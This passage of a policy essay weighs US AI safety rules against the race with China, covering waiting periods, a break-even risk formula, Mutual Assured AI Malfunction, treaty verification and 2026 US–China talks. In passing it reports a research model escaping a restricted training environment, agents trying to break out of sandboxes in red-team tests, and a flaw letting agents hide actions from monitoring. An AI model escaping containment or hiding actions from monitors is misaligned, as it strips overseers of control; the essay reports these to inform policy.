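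If each wait delays American progress by its full length, a 60-day wait would use up 22 percent of a nine-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use up 50 percent of a six-month lead. Three 90-day waits, after three successive models, could use up an entire nine-month lead. If the lead is only three months, the low end of the range for late 2026, a single 90-day wait could use it up.

The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60 to 90 day wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

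The length of a wait can be a misleading guide to how much it delays dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic's voluntary measures show. The company is delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which Lifland's group estimates delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps with research. If the company kept this up throughout an intelligence explosion, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

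A pause of a given length gives up more progress when development is faster. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. At that speed, a 90-day pause would give up as much progress as a 180-day pause would have a year earlier.

China might also slow down when the United States does. If *d* is the American delay and a share *s* of it slows China too, the lead shrinks by

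*d*(1 − *s*).

If the delay is four months and *s* is one half, the United States loses two months of its lead. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that compares America to a speedboat pulling a water skier. Chinese developers rely on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes this to a shortage of computing power, and estimates that China has about a tenth as much as America.

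Anthropic similarly says that distillation and evasion of chip export controls keep China close behind the US, and thinks that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, and its estimate doesn't separate the effect of stopping distillation from the effect of enforcing the chip controls.

All this suggests that *s* is above zero, but doesn't show how large it is. It is probably small for a short delay, since Chinese developers would still be learning from models that American companies had already released. It should rise in a longer delay, unless Chinese developers start to lead with their own ideas. Krishnan thinks they could, given China's record in electric cars and solar panels.

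On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network's filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

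The eleven-day pause equaled 4 to 6 percent of a lead of six to nine months, and it applied only to OpenAI. It removed a known danger while giving up little of the lead. But OpenAI had specific problems to fix and needed nobody's permission to resume. Finding out whether a model secretly pursues its own aims could take much longer, and so could an official review.

Some rules remove danger without stopping AI development. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do this kind of work all year.

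### The break-even test

Premise 4 compares two dangers, so we have to put both in one calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the United States is first, and *e* the amount by which the rules lower it. (In the first section's inequality, *p* stood for what is *e* here.) Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if an unregulated United States is first, *b* the amount by which the rules lower *a*, and *c* the chance of catastrophe if China is first.

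Without the rules, the total chance of catastrophe is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

With them, it is

(*p* − *e*)(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *p* + *e*)*c*.

When a Chinese win is more dangerous than a regulated American one, so that *c* > *a* − *b*, the second total is lower than the first if

*e* < *pb* / (*c* − *a* + *b*).

If *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.40, the rules lower the total danger as long as they reduce the United States' chance of being first by less than about 7 percentage points. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. If the rules cut the danger by only half a percentage point (*b* = 0.005), the limit is about 1 percentage point. The table gives the limit for other values of *c*, in percentage points.

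| Chance of catastrophe if China is first (*c*) | Limit on *e* if *b* = 0.03 | Limit on *e* if *b* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.6 |

In the top row, a Chinese win is no more dangerous than an unregulated American one, so the rules pass the test however much they shorten the American lead. People who fear a permanent Chinese dictatorship should count it as a catastrophe and choose a high *c*. If they think it less bad than human extinction, they should lower *c*, because the test treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

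The test also requires converting a delay into *e*. Suppose the margin by which the United States will beat China follows a bell curve centered on 7.5 months, the middle of Sacks's estimate. A standard deviation of 8.9 months gives the United States an 80 percent chance of being first. Losing three to six days would then lower that chance by about half a percentage point or less, and losing two months would lower it by 7 points.

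On these assumptions, disclosure laws pass the test if Alexander is roughly right, even with *b* as low as 0.005 and *c* at 0.40. Amodei's wait is a much closer call. If the race ends when AI can do all AI research, the wait loses two months and just about breaks even with *b* at 0.03. If the race ends when AI can do nearly all white-collar work, the delay of three and a half to five months loses 13 to 19 points. The wait would then have to remove six to nine of the ten points of danger in *a*, which is a lot. If half the delay also slowed China, removing two to four points would be enough.

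Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much danger a wait could remove. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. If Lifland is right, a 60-to-90-day wait in the United States alone has a small *b* and could fail the test.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He backs three bills to do so, including the Chip Security Act. If tighter chip controls added two months to the lead, they would offset a wait that shortened it by two months. But the United States could also adopt the controls without the wait, so they would make up for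 the lost time without making the wait any more useful.

Aschenbrenner's case for keeping a lead in order to use it for safety implies that a shrinking lead raises *a* by leaving less time for precautions. If a rule removes three points of danger through better testing but adds one through haste, *b* is 0.02 rather than 0.03, and the limit on *e* falls from 7 points to 5. Making a wait mandatory would at least stop American companies from skipping it to get ahead of each other.

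## Deterrence and agreement as alternatives to outrunning China

The break-even test assumes that American rules shorten the US lead while China carries on as before. But a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage can speed up its own project, attack the rival's, or offer to stop if the rival stops too.

### How a race can defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two beliefs that motivate the race are both true. One is that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

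If American superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. It might gamble that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would lead only to a limited war. It could also steal the research and keep pace, leaving the United States with no lasting lead. Better security makes theft harder, which makes an attack more tempting.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US superintelligence project and find none convincing. China might not recognize the significance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might try to hide the project, but the data centers would use too much power and too many chips to stay secret. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could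 spare time for safety.

A decisive advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in ability, which in their view also makes loss of control more likely. If developers do keep control, the few people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to stage a coup at home. That bears on premise 4, because an American win that ended American democracy would be less of an improvement over a Chinese win.

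The whole argument depends on superintelligence giving a decisive advantage, which Fearon and others dispute. Their doubts also weaken the case for racing, because without a decisive advantage there is much less to race for. Some of the argument's other steps are weaker. To attack a nuclear power, leaders would have to fear its AI project more than its retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war, but players in a war game face no real consequences. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is. They point out that most American politicians want a general technological advantage over China, which the country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore of little relevance to someone who mainly wants American companies to dominate the market.

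Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is possible, and illustrate this with a simple game. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. The United States can then expect 10*q* points if it holds back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) if it races, so holding back is better when

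*q* > 1/9.

An 11 or 12 percent chance of Chinese restraint would be enough, so inspections could be far from perfect.

The threshold is this low because a country that races alone gets only 2 points. If it gets *w* points, the threshold is 1/(11 − *w*), which is one half when *w* is 9 and certainty when *w* is 10. If *w* is above 10, each country will race even when it is sure the other has stopped. Aschenbrenner thinks a country well ahead of its rivals could win everything and still have time to be careful, which implies a high *w*. Katzke and Futerman think such a country would probably be attacked, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Most of the disagreement about whether a treaty could work is about the value of *w*, which nobody can measure.

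### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of attack can keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They object to the Commission's Manhattan Project for much the same reasons as Katzke and Futerman. Satellites would easily spot the site, they say, and China would not stand by while the United States built an AI that would let it dictate terms or that it might lose control of. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail too, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a "hands-off" strategy as neither credible nor coherent as security policy. Its supporters make the race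 argument in its broadest form, opposing even tests for weapons-related abilities in case these let China win.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, because they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or its developers lost control. The rivals' options range from espionage, covert interference and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers, though the authors think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Putting a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. The authors say that this situation largely exists already and that they are not calling for attacks.

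They do think governments must keep the standoff stable by making clear in advance which acts would provoke which responses and by building large data centers far from cities. Governments should also agree not to fortify the data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. The standoff is meant to buy time for a slow intelligence explosion under international supervision, with a very low tolerance for risk. They take their standard from the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in a race would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control.

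Threats of sabotage won't deter terrorists, so the second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, by licensing sales, carrying out inspections, and using firmware that reports each chip's approximate location. They would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills. Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to be secure against the best foreign intelligence services, but Hendrycks and colleagues want them to be secure only against well-funded terrorists. They think the stronger security would take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also think it would make rivals more likely to resort to sabotage.

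The third part is competition. The United States depends on Taiwan for its best AI chips, so a Chinese invasion of the island could wipe out the American advantage. The authors therefore want subsidies for chip factories at home. They also want drones that don't need Chinese parts, easier immigration for AI scientists, and wider military use of AI, with human approval for the more serious attacks.

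They propose fairly light rules for American developers. The government would have to test each company's safeguards against misuse, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. If someone used a model to cause grave harm, the law would presume the developer partly responsible. They advise against licensing, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They agree with Sacks about liability and approval, but would make testing compulsory.

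If MAIM works, it weakens the race argument considerably. The United States could use sabotage to stop a Chinese push for superintelligence, so a rule that shortened the US lead by two months would hardly change China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage. But this answers only the part of the argument about a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for the United States to stay strong in ordinary economic and military competition, and it doesn't estimate how much its own proposed rules would weaken the country there.

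### Would sabotage deter?

Several critics doubted in 2025 that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. They include David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation. They questioned whether a state could detect a rival's project in time, whether sabotage would stop it, and where the threshold for an attack would lie.

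Hendrycks and colleagues answer that detection is feasible because AI companies are easy to spy on and large data centers are easy to see. The data centers are easy to see, but a company could take the most dangerous step, handing AI research over to AI systems, inside one that has been running for years. If research then went ten times as fast, as in their example, a spy agency that took a month to notice would have missed ten months of progress at the old pace.

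Sabotage is also a less certain punishment than a nuclear strike, because a developer with backup copies may lose only a few weeks. Proponents reply that the attacker can escalate, if necessary by threatening targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence risks military escalation. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. The paper also questions whether deterrence could do more than slow AI down, though it counts slowing both sides as an advantage over racing.

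The threshold is hard to set because every leading company already uses AI in its research, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes a bid for domination. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other where they draw the line and use inspections to distinguish threatening projects from data centers that only serve customers. Both suggestions are sensible, but they require the rivals to negotiate. MAIM is supposed to work without lengthy treaty talks, but it would probably be stable only if the rivals agreed to much of what a treaty would contain.

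### A treaty that can survive cheating

Aschenbrenner objects that "breakout" from a treaty, a secret dash by one party, would be too easy. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he compares an AI treaty with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a crash program could have given one side overwhelming superiority. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble complete disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

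He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. In return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He has in mind a lead of about two years, far more than the United States has now. His plan also requires China to do nothing drastic while it falls behind, but he expects China to be tempted to launch a last-ditch attack.

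How easy a breakout would be depends on what inspectors can see. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections tend to reveal either too little to reassure the other side or so much that they endanger the country inspected. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and when it isn't built into the whole economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would come much closer to meeting both, because it would need the very largest data centers and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or to use much less computing power. Inspectors would also have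 to know what the chips are computing, since developers can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to run automated researchers.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the plan in an interview that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Their AI developers would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centers, but customers' data would stay private. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other could check that it did.

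The plan guards against a breakout in two ways. First, about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, which would leave only a small remainder for a secret project. The equipment for checking these data centers would cost less than $10 billion at first, and would later add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. Second, if the deal collapsed, the parties would lose the computing power they had added since signing it. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

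These measures would make cheating slower and less rewarding, but they wouldn't restore the American lead. Plan A deliberately lets other countries catch up, and published research would stay public even if the treaty were broken. Someone who thinks a Chinese win would be far worse than an American one should count this as a serious drawback. Kokotajlo's team gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. He still prefers it because he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues.

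In his September essay, Amodei proposed starting with rules at home, then coordinating among democracies, and finally making an agreement with China. Under this plan, the first safety rules don't have to wait for an agreement with China, but the American lead has to last through the first two stages.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. Shortly before the September summit, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. The leaders then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed to hold a "Super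 Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said that Trump agreed to the alert channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

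The November meeting in Shenzhen was friendly, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump, who had already rejected global control of AI at the United Nations, repeated that the United States opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

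None of these agreements limits what either country may build, so they fall far short of Plan A. An alert channel could still stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, which is useful whether the two countries rely on deterrence or sign a treaty. The talks are also evidence against Aschenbrenner's expectation that serious cooperation would have to wait until China was losing, but only weak evidence, because neither side has yet given up anything valuable.

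### Do rules at home help or hurt a deal?

A negotiator might not want the United States to regulate first. If it slows down unilaterally, it has nothing left to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. Beijing could welcome the American law, promise nothing and use the time to catch up.

Kokotajlo now thinks the opposite, that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that an American slowdown would slow both. Sunstein thinks domestic rules can also spur international action. American officials can hardly ask China to accept limits that they say would ruin American companies. They would also have more to contribute to an exchange of testing methods if the law required American companies to undergo the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that strict American tracking of chips would encourage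 China to track its own, because both countries would suffer if terrorists got hold of the chips.

The bargaining objection hardly applies to published safety plans or compulsory tests. These measures reduce the American lead so little that China would concede almost nothing in exchange for them, so the United States can adopt them without weakening its bargaining position. China also already has compulsory tests of its own.

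The argument from competition with China is much stronger against waiting periods and limits on the pace of development, which could use up much of the American lead if China didn't slow down too. What China would do depends on how much it thinks it could gain by racing alone, which is *w* in the trust dilemma. If Beijing expects to gain little, visible American restraint makes its own restraint more likely, but if it expects a decisive advantage, it will keep going. Congress could guard against this by writing a limit that expires after a fixed period unless China adopts an equivalent one. This would require a way to check that China had done so, which the two governments haven't yet agreed on.
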